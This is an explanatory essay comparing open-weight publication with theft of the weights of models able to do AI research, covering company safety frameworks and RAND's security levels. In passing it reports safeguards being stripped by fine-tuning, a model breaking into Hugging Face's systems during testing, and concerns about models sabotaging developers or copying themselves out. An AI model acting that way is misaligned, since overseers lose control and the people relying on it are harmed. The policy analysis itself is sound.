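# Publishing Versus Stealing the Weights of AI Models That Can Do AI Research

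## Model weights, AI research capability and the two ways weights leave a developer

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial neural network learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, often has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the weights, a little standard code and enough computers can run the model. Weights can leave the company that trained the model in two ways. The company may put them on the internet for anyone to download, which is an open-weight release, or an outsider or an employee may copy them without permission, which is weight theft.

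Some people argue that releasing the weights of a model that can do AI research deserves the same judgement as if someone had stolen them, even though publishing weights is lawful and often welcome and stealing them is a crime. A copy of such a model helps its holder build a stronger one. People mean at least three different things by this claim, and some could be true while others are false.

### Why a copy is a working model

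Most people use a model without having its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends text to the developer's servers through an interface (an API), and the servers send back an answer. The developer can check who the users are, monitor their requests, limit their use and block them.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the model takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or some $200,000 before servers and electricity. Running it at full numerical precision raises that to about $300,000. For DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, the paper puts the chips at $256,000. These are early 2025 prices, and a user can also rent the machines by the hour. Companies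 and governments can easily afford this, but it is a real barrier for a student.

Safeguards are easily lost once a model's weights leave the developer. Some, such as input and output filters, are separate programs that a user running a private copy can leave off. Others are trained into the weights as a tendency to refuse certain requests, which fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can remove. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had fine-tuned them specifically to lack safeguards. Casper estimated that the best techniques for making a model resist such tampering withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile training.

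### What AI research capability is

AI research capability is a model's ability to do the work of AI researchers and engineers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides that work into implementation (writing code, debugging, running experiments) and research taste (choosing problems and experiments, and drawing the right conclusions from results).

Models already do a good deal of the work inside the companies that make them. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of research and development work that AI systems finished with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research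 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents had finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents over that period, so the rise does not measure capability alone.

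Research taste is harder to measure, because good ideas with bad code can look much like bad ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn address this by using the same model to write the code in every run. The model under test describes an experiment in words. The coding model then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result, and the model under test decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight tasks include curating training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave 24 human experts, several of them recently at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the same budgets and coding model, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

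The resulting score is a ratio of computing time. If the human baseline needs 20 hours on the chip to reach some result and a model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of what the experts cost per run. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The tasks give quick feedback and are easy to check, which is not true of all research. Because each run uses one chip, a multiplier of 2 means that a model reaches the same result in half the time on the same hardware, not that it could do so with half the hardware.

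The ability to do AI research is unusual among the AI capabilities that worry people because it can be used to improve itself. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then makes better AI systems that enlarge it again. They estimate that once models reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Whether the loop then speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. If *r* is below 1, diminishing returns cause progress to fade; at 1, progress holds steady; above 1, it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. They cite historical estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with wide uncertainty.

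Weights alone do not make a leading laboratory, because research also takes computing power for experiments, training data and the know-how to build models. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief learns little of that know-how from the weights.

### Publication and theft on five points

Both routes end with a copy on a computer that the developer does not control. Next to ordinary use through the developer's servers, they look like this:

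| | Use through the developer's servers | Open-weight release | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the weights | Nobody outside | Anyone who downloads them | The thief, and whoever gets them from the thief |
| Who knows | No copy to know about | Everyone | The thief; the developer only if it notices |
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes | No | Not of the stolen copy |
| Can it patch the model? | Yes | Not the copies already out | Not the stolen copy |
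| Can it recall the model? | Yes, by ending the service | No | No |

Monitoring, patching and recall all depend on the model running on the developer's machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation showed that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model that August, the company could have published a corrected file, but nobody would have had to use it. The model had over three million downloads a month.

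Theft removes the same controls, but only for the thief and anyone the thief shares the weights with. Everyone else still uses the model through the developer's servers, where filters and account checks apply.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five properties that set downloadable models apart, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater customizability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and the developer's inability to monitor use. A stolen model has all of these except broader access.

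The two routes differ in who receives the weights and who knows about it. A thief has to get past the developer's security. RAND, a research organisation, grades such security in five levels, and the strongest are meant to stop everyone except the most capable states, or even those states. Thieves of a well-guarded model will therefore be few and well resourced. Publishing the weights also makes them available to everyone else who can pay for the hardware, from university groups to criminals.

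A publisher can choose the release date, run tests beforehand and give partial access first, which Casper and colleagues call staged deployment. After release, outsiders can examine the model in detail, as safety researchers did with DeepSeek R1, and network defenders know what attackers may be using. If a thief keeps the theft secret, governments and companies may face a capability that they, and perhaps the developer, believe is still secure.

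### Three versions of the equivalence claim

In the *same object* version, the thief and the downloader hold the same model, with safeguards that either can remove. This is right if they have the same file, but an intruder might copy an internal version that was never trained to refuse, while a company would normally publish one that was. A publisher can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which is harder to reverse than a refusal, though Casper and colleagues report mixed results. Filtering offers little here because AI research draws on the same programming and machine-learning skills that customers pay for, and a developer could hardly remove them and keep a useful product.

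A model can also become more capable after its weights leave the developer. In a forum thread titled *we have no plan for preventing loss of control in open*, one commenter proposed that open releases should stop short of models able to do AI research. Another replied that this is not enough, because people can draw out a model's latent abilities later. The reply's example was Meta's Llama 3 405B, published in July 2024, which people could cheaply turn into a "thinking" model using a dataset of about 1,000 worked chains of reasoning from February 2025. The method did not exist when Meta released the weights. A test on the day the weights are published or stolen therefore gives a lower bound on what the model will eventually be able to do.

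The *same rule* version is about conduct and holds that a developer that must protect a model from theft must not publish it. Its premise comes from the companies' own safety frameworks, the published policies in which they say what protections a given capability requires. METR, an independent evaluator, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In each policy METR studied, the developer commits to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as its models approach capability thresholds, and automated AI research is among the thresholds that such policies use. The rule is categorical, whereas *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which the assessed risk of each model decides how openly to release it.

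The *same harm* version holds that the two events are equally bad. It is the most demanding version because it could fail in either direction. Publication might be worse because more people get the weights, or theft might be worse because it is secret. If publication is worse, the same-harm version is false and the same-rule version becomes easier to defend. Much then depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models. Zhang warns that estimates of marginal risk are hard to interpret because the people making the comparisons rarely use the same baseline.

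### The dominance argument for the same rule

The case for the same rule goes roughly as follows. Let *H(G)* be the expected harm from a group *G* having the weights, beyond any harm the developer itself might do with them. Let *T* be the actors who might steal the model and *E* everyone who could download it. A developer that guards its weights still accepts some chance *p* of theft, and so an expected harm of *p* × *H(T)*. It spends money on security because *H(T)* is large enough to justify the expense of lowering *p*.

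Publication hands the weights to all of *E*, which includes *T*, since anyone who would break in to get the file would also download it. If adding a holder never reduces the harm, *H(E)* is at least as large as *H(T)*. Publication also makes its harm certain, while theft causes harm only with probability *p*. By this reasoning, a developer that protects its model from theft by a hostile state and then publishes it has given the model to that state and to everyone else.

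The argument fails if adding holders can reduce the harm. Suppose the danger lies mainly in one actor having a research-capable model that its rivals lack. *H* would then be larger for a single secret holder than for the whole world. Chan and colleagues warn that actors with privileged or secret access to frontier systems could threaten existing institutions, and they also note that the spread of capabilities could help to preserve checks on power. This would justify publication only if the other recipients had enough hardware to act as a counterweight and their copies did more for defence than for attack. Zhang doubts that defence would benefit more in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs one successful exploit and a defender has to cover every opening, and cites early polling of experts who lean towards expecting offence to benefit more, at least in the short term.

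It can also fail even if *H* behaves as the argument requires, if publication does enough good. Publication, unlike theft, gives the public independent research and a wider choice of suppliers. A developer could then consistently treat theft as pure loss and publication as a larger risk worth taking, provided the benefits exceeded *H(E)*. The benefits needed depend on how bad the worst recipients are, and the developer cannot choose its recipients.

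A third response is that the developer may guard the weights for reasons other than danger. It may be protecting an expensive asset, or the same servers may hold its code and training methods. In either case, guarding the weights doesn't imply that they would be dangerous in other hands. This response only partly works, because the safety frameworks tie security to dangerous capabilities.

The argument compares theft and publication of the same model on the same day, but a model that needs guarding now may be unremarkable within a year. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If equally capable models are already available when the developer publishes, *H(E)* may be close to zero. But then *H(T)* is also close to zero, and the developer no longer has a safety reason to guard the model against theft.

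## Company safety frameworks: security against theft and the exception for open release

The same-rule version of the equivalence claim says that a developer must not publish what it must guard. It rests on the companies' safety frameworks. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the strongest public models, all treat AI research capability as a reason to guard weights, but they handle publication differently. Google may accept it if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, OpenAI reopens its risk assessment, and Anthropic has no rule about it. The companies write these policies themselves and revise them often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

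### Google's two research thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) applies to the company's most advanced models, which Google DeepMind builds. It centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. Two of these levels concern machine-learning research. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches "automation level 1" when it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

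Google recommends SL3 on RAND's scale for acceleration and SL4 for automation. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and SL4 should stop most operations by leading state hackers. In Google's outline of the levels, SL3 means, among other things, that no employee can access the weights alone, and SL4 adds isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its detailed lists of measures, and notes that RAND did not design the scale specifically for this purpose.

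Google gives similar reasons for securing models at both levels, but the reasons are stronger for the automation level. With unrestricted access to a model at the acceleration level, a hostile actor could move much faster towards stronger models and other dangerous capabilities, and a theft could have lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it. At the automation level, an actor with enough computing power could quickly get far beyond every other threshold in the framework. Google writes that this could be catastrophic if nobody can effectively defend against rapidly improving and possibly superhuman AI in hostile hands. It therefore recommends SL4 for this level, even though such strict security may hold back innovation considerably.

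These reasons apply equally to a published model, because the danger comes from unrestricted access, and anyone who downloads the weights has as much access as a thief. When Google explains why it guards weights, it mentions their release alongside tampering, because either may let people remove the safeguards.

In other areas, theft and publication are less alike. For models that could help people with low or medium resources cause severe harm with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, Google recommends only SL2+, its own level slightly above SL2, partly because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to carry out a serious theft. Publishing the model would give them access to it, so the SL2+ recommendation is a poor guide to how dangerous publication would be.

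Turning the weights into a stronger model takes a lot of computing power, and the states and companies that have it include those best able to steal the weights. The people who could do the most harm with a published copy are therefore more likely than in the case of weapons to be people who could have stolen one, which makes it more plausible that publication and theft would do the same harm. The overlap is only partial, because many companies with large clusters would download a model that they would never steal.

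Google stops at SL3 for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from a model alone. In a laboratory, such a system would include the software that launches experiments, the company's code and data, and staff who know how to check the results. A thief who copies only the weights gets none of this. The theft therefore does less damage, and Google concludes that it does not justify security measures that would substantially slow research.

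That is a reasonable argument about theft of the weights alone, although an intruder who reaches the weights may take the code as well. It is less reassuring about open release, after which outside developers can build tools around the model and share them with everyone who has a copy. Jaffe and Sherburn's results also suggest that much of the research ability is in the model itself, at least on tasks with quick feedback, since Claude Opus 5.5 outdid their experts without a laboratory's workflow around it. Google no longer makes this argument at the automation level, presumably because a model that can do any research team's work could also rebuild the workflow.

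Google judges whether a model has reached these thresholds partly by its own rate of progress. It generally tests conservatively, because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. It relaxes this for AI research, on the grounds that no other group is likely to put significantly more effort into the field than a frontier company does. That assumption is plausible while Google holds the only copy of a model, but weaker once the model is published, because outsiders can go on improving it for years with methods that did not exist at the release, as the case of Llama 3 405B showed.

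The acceleration level also depends on what a laboratory has achieved with the model, so the same weights might reach it at a company that uses them well but not at one that uses them badly. A thief would get the same file from either company. A developer deciding whether to publish would need a test of the model itself.

### The exception for open release

A model that reaches either research threshold must meet a security condition. It must also meet a deployment condition if Google wants to deploy it outside the company, or inside the company for high-risk work such as automating AI research.

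Google treats the security condition as met if it has applied the recommended level, if it judges its existing security adequate (for example, because that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models), or if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The same wording appears for the misuse thresholds and for both research thresholds. The security condition alone would therefore not stop Google from publishing the weights of a model it wants to protect from state hackers, if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

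This contradicts the same-rule version directly, and rests on the benefits that publication has and theft lacks.

The deployment condition still applies under the exception. Posting weights online is an external deployment, which Google defines as release to anyone outside the company. Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level, and support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that others can assess. But most of the safeguards Google lists for research-capable models (limits on what the model can reach, monitoring, and auditing) work only while Google runs the model. Alignment training remains in the published weights, and fine-tuning can undo it. A safety case for an open release would therefore have to show that the model is acceptably safe without these safeguards.

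A strict reading of the deployment condition would block nearly everything the exception allows, and Google does not explain how the two fit together. The deployment condition requires the risk to be acceptable, whereas the exception only requires it to be smaller than the benefits. Google also admits that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis, and it wants its precautions to balance safety with innovation, so it has room for a lenient reading.

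The deployment condition is stricter in one respect for research than for misuse. Google's list of considerations for judging misuse risk includes what other publicly available models can do, so a release may add little risk if similar models with weak safeguards are already out. Its list for research risk omits this. That list only gives examples, so Google could still consider other available models, but for research the framework mentions them only in connection with security.

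### What could justify publishing a model that needs SL4

Google sets no standard of evidence for the exception, though its reasons for SL4 indicate what the evidence would have to address. The danger depends on a hostile actor having enough computing power, the model quickly taking that actor far past current capabilities, and the rest of the world having no effective defence.

Google might argue that every group with enough computing power already has an equally good model. If so, the exception would add nothing, because most of the reason for SL4 would disappear too, and Google already allows a lower security level for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection.

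A company might instead give a team of its own researchers the weights, a large cluster and several months to build the strongest model they could. This would be the most direct evidence of how far an attacker could get, but a serious test would mean building the dangerous successor to find out whether anyone could. A failure would also show only that this team had failed with the methods available at the time.

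Evidence of a working defence would help most. Google recommends only SL2+ for cybersecurity, partly because automated defence and social adaptation can respond to a theft. It makes no equivalent argument for AI research.

The exception matters only for a model that would still be dangerous in the wrong hands and whose publication would do more good than harm, which is hard to establish. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would bring $100 billion in benefits and the feared catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The release would break even if it raised the probability of catastrophe by one in a thousand, so Google would have to be confident that the increase is smaller. If it ran 50 independent tests and none ended badly, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. A larger benefit or a smaller catastrophe would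 relax the requirement, but tests alone could not come close to settling the question.

The benefits are also easy to overestimate. Users could get much of a published model's value from cheap access through Google's servers, and safety researchers could work on the weights under contract. The relevant benefit is what open release adds to these alternatives, such as independence from Google as a supplier and the freedom of anyone to study the model. Google's wording does not require this comparison.

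Google makes the decision itself. An "appropriate governance function" approves external deployments, and the company describes legal, compliance and safety reviews, but it does not name the body or its members. It may involve outside experts where it thinks this appropriate, and it aims to tell governments about a model whose dangerous capabilities pose an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework does not require Google to publish its weighing of benefits and risks before a release that it cannot undo.

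### Anthropic: theft and product use, but no rule on publication

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The industry-wide recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not bind itself to them.

Anthropic's research threshold covers AI systems that could take over the work of large, first-rate research teams, or speed it up enormously, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, its evaluations look only at AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic sees or expects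 progress at least twice as fast as both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

Doubling the rate means getting two years of progress in one. If larger computers and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, since doubling the input may not double progress. In July Anthropic added that the overall pace has to be rising. It would not count the threshold as met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

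At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a frontier developer make a strong argument that no one who might misuse its models, including teams backed by the most capable states, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require roughly SL4 security. In its own, looser plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, and regular public risk reports, but not SL4.

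Anthropic's policy mentions weights only in connection with theft, unauthorised access or tampering, and has no rule on publishing them. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights private, so it may have seen no need for such a rule. This leaves a gap in the recommendation, because someone who downloads a published model has neither stolen it nor clearly used the developer's product. But if a state-backed team can download the weights, the developer could hardly argue that the team gains nothing dangerous from them. In effect, the recommendation applies the same rule to publication and theft, which is the opposite of Google's position.

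Anthropic has not always regarded theft as the main danger from models that can do AI research. Its earlier AI R&D-4 threshold described a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it explained that the dangers it had in mind at this threshold mostly did not depend on theft of the weights. It was more concerned that models working internally might sabotage the company. That can happen without the weights being stolen or released, so a framework that concentrates on it gives little guidance on whether to guard the weights or publish them.

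In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that it was relying on more subjective assessments than it liked. Later that month it rewrote its safety policy and replaced the old thresholds.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed current models do. Anthropic itself recommends that a frontier developer in that position have something like SL4 security. A developer of open-weight models could not use the same test to decide which release to hold back, because the test concerns how fast a company expects to progress and does not identify a particular set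 of weights that has become too dangerous to lose.

### OpenAI: security controls without misuse safeguards

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then requires security controls, including strict access limits, round-the-clock intrusion monitoring and independent audits, but does not state them in terms of RAND's levels.

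OpenAI requires only security controls for a model with High research ability, and customers may use the model without any special restriction. For High ability in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to the public. It explains that High research ability is an early sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and that by then the company should have made significant progress on the security it will need at Critical. It does not describe any severe harm that a thief could do with a research assistant of this quality.

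The security requirement at High is therefore partly preparation. This lends some support to one answer to the dominance argument, that a developer may guard weights for reasons other than the harm they would do if others had them. The support is limited because OpenAI's general definition of High is a level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level when it can improve itself recursively. OpenAI would recognise this if it had a research agent of superhuman ability, or if a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI commits to halting development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, so it should not face the question of publishing the model before then.

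OpenAI does not forbid publishing High models. It treats releasing weights as a change in deployment, and if that change means its existing capability or safeguard reports no longer apply, it assesses the model again. Testers should then approximate what outsiders could do, which for open weights includes fine-tuning. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes such tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity.

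It is unclear how this process applies to self-improvement. OpenAI would struggle to justify releasing the weights of a model that is High in biology, because the required safeguards against misuse would not survive the release. A model that is High only in self-improvement does not have to meet that requirement. It needs only security controls, which lose their purpose once anyone can download the weights. The text supports two readings of the requirement to limit access. It could be a ban on publication, in which case OpenAI follows the same-rule version without stating it. It could also lapse when OpenAI chooses to publish, in which case nothing specific to research ability would prevent the release.

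OpenAI is clearer than Google about who would decide such a case. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Version 2 will probably be replaced soon. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing and a forthcoming model called Astra seemed to have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needs a broader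 approach than the current framework. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases in training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026).

Both events are relevant to publication, although neither was about research ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that broke out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI could respond by pausing some training and adding monitoring, which uses about 20% of the computing power that it monitors, but it could not have added monitoring to copies of a published model.

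OpenAI released Astra in September through its own servers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it was the company's first model with a Critical rating, and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards before the release by encrypting the stored copies of the weights, tightening access to them, and setting up monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users let the model operate tools. A Critical rating was thus compatible with wide public use, but it would be much harder to reconcile with an open release, which would remove all of these protections.

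### Does security help if only some developers have it?

Google believes that all of its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole frontier AI field applies them, and will otherwise be of limited use to society, a point it repeats for SL4. Anthropic gave a related reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It said that if one developer pauses to put precautions in place while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

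Suppose five developers hold equally capable models, and a hostile actor needs a copy of only one. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen, the actor gets a copy with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the actor's chance falls to about 35%, so a nine-point reduction in that developer's risk lowers the overall risk by only about six points. If one of the other four publishes its weights, the actor's chance is 100%, and the first developer's better security does not reduce it.

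A single release can therefore cancel the value of every other developer's security, as long as the models are equivalent. In this respect publication does more damage than theft, because a theft gives the weights to one actor, and good security at the other developers still helps keep the capability from everyone else.

All three companies make some allowance for weak protection elsewhere, but on different terms:

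| | What may change | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The security level that it applies | Similar models have weaker security, and Google judges that matching them is adequate |
| Anthropic | Its decision to go ahead despite high risk across the industry | It explains the comparison with competitors; if this plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve |
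| OpenAI | The safeguards that it requires in the area concerned | It rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, admits the change publicly, adds no meaningful risk overall, and stays more protective than that developer |

Google's terms leave the most room for standards to fall. A published model has no protection against copying, so any level of security is at least as strong. Read literally, the policy could let a competitor's open release justify weak security for every Google model of similar ability. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer prevents standards from falling all the way, but they could still fall gradually if each company stays only slightly more protective than the last.

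The main reply to Google's argument is that frontier models are rarely equivalent, as shown by the lag that Casper and colleagues estimate for open-weight models. Publishing last year's model does not make it safe for this year's model to be stolen. A careful developer's security mostly delays hostile actors, and that delay is valuable if the danger is that one of them will move quickly while defences are not ready, as Google fears at the automation level. There would be no delay if developers published each generation as soon as they had trained it.

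Security also has benefits that do not depend on competitors. Google wants security to prevent people from tampering with the weights and to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. An intruder who plants a hidden instruction in a model endangers everyone who relies on it, even if similar models are available elsewhere.

The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If every developer decides that its own security is pointless because others have none, then none of them will have any. If they all expect the others to be secure, security is worthwhile. Economists call this a weakest-link game, and the usual remedies are agreements, common rules and conditional promises. Anthropic makes some conditional promises. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their overall risk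 reduction, and delay its own development until it can. It also suggests that developers under a credible common safety regime need not treat each other as potential thieves, which would make such a regime easier to join.

The risk that other developers will leak their models does not give a developer a reason to publish its own. In the example with five developers, the chance that at least one of the other four loses its weights is about 34%. If the fifth publishes its model, the chance that a model becomes public rises to 100%. The argument that others will probably leak anyway is sound only once an equivalent model is already public, which is why OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation before it lowers its safeguards. By then there is little left to protect at that level of ability. Most of the responsibility lies with whoever published first, and later publishers can fairly claim to have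 added almost nothing.

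## Weight theft: the RAND security study and the AI 2027 scenario

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how someone might steal a frontier model and what it would take to stop them. Google and Anthropic take the security levels in their frameworks from it. The levels measure how hard a theft is, but the harm it does depends on what the thief can then do with the weights. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which China steals a research-capable American model. Its numbers are informed guesses, but they are specific enough to work out what would change if the American company had published the model instead.

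### How RAND set its five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists, 14 senior people at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They also searched academic papers, official documents and press reports for real attacks.

"Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attackers into five classes by money, expertise, staff and existing access. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can. The report lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing login details, defeating access controls, going around the main defences, attacking the AI system itself, tapping hard-to-reach networks, entering premises, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff. Attackers have already used the large majority of these methods against real targets.

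The experts then estimated, on a five-point scale, how likely each class was to succeed with each method in one operation against an average technology company with only standard protections. RAND defined a security level for each class as the protection a system needs to resist that class. It generally put each protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. The attackers' resources in this table come from the summary of RAND's classes in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario.

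| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can spend |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Up to $1 million and several months, with about 10 professionals |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million and a year, with about 100 people |
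| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion and several years, with about 1,000 people |

SL2 mostly requires applying good standard practice everywhere. At SL3 a company must assume the attacker may be an employee, so it gives few people access to the weights and sets up two independent layers of defence. SL4 requires four layers and relies more on hardware, because state hackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. SL5 requires eight layers and disconnects the weights from outside networks except when the model is serving users.

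A strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Good software security is little help if an intruder can bribe an administrator or find a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. RAND also found eight methods that are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Even a company fully defended against criminals may have no protection against these.

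The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, including states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The experts disagreed most about the part of the scale that includes SL4, the level Google and Anthropic recommend for automated research. RAND suspects that its estimates understate the threat, because most state operations never become public.

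A company that has reached a security level could still have its weights stolen. Dean quantifies RAND's definition by saying that a company has reached a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating a two-month attempt to steal the weights by the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop. If a state made six independent attempts in a year against a company that only just met this standard for states, it would have a 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, chance of getting the weights.

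### Whether a company can reach SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist. RAND expected that companies would need help from national security agencies and that some of the work could take years.

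Isolating the weights is particularly difficult for a company that sells access to its model, because it has to run them on systems that serve millions of customers. Weights on a disconnected machine are much easier to guard. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some thought security was impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

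Dean reports a poll of 27 participants at an AI security workshop in November 2024, in which 63% agreed that no company would successfully put SL5 in place for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. 56% disagreed that a government could secure a whole frontier development effort to SL5 within six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and had a budget above $100 billion. The sample is small, and people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most.

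Design work has progressed since then. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility with strictly separated parts, links that carry data in only one direction, and mathematically verified communication between components. An essay from the think tank IFP, by some of the people who worked on the 2024 study, calls for a national sprint towards SL5. Neither describes a working facility.

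RAND's study leaves open whether a developer should publish a model. It excludes public models because securing particular copies of them no longer has any point. It suggests that developers decide whether to publish a model by asking whether its risks justify controlling access to it. The same question determines how well to guard the weights, so this is close to the same-rule version of the equivalence claim. But RAND does not set a level of risk above which a developer must keep its weights private.

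### Weight security in 2026

The leading laboratories are at about SL3. On 4 December the Financial Times cited security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The rating came from two people familiar with the matter. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies broadly at SL3.

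In April 2025, Dean similarly forecast that the leading American company would be at 3.3 on a continuous version of the scale in December 2026.

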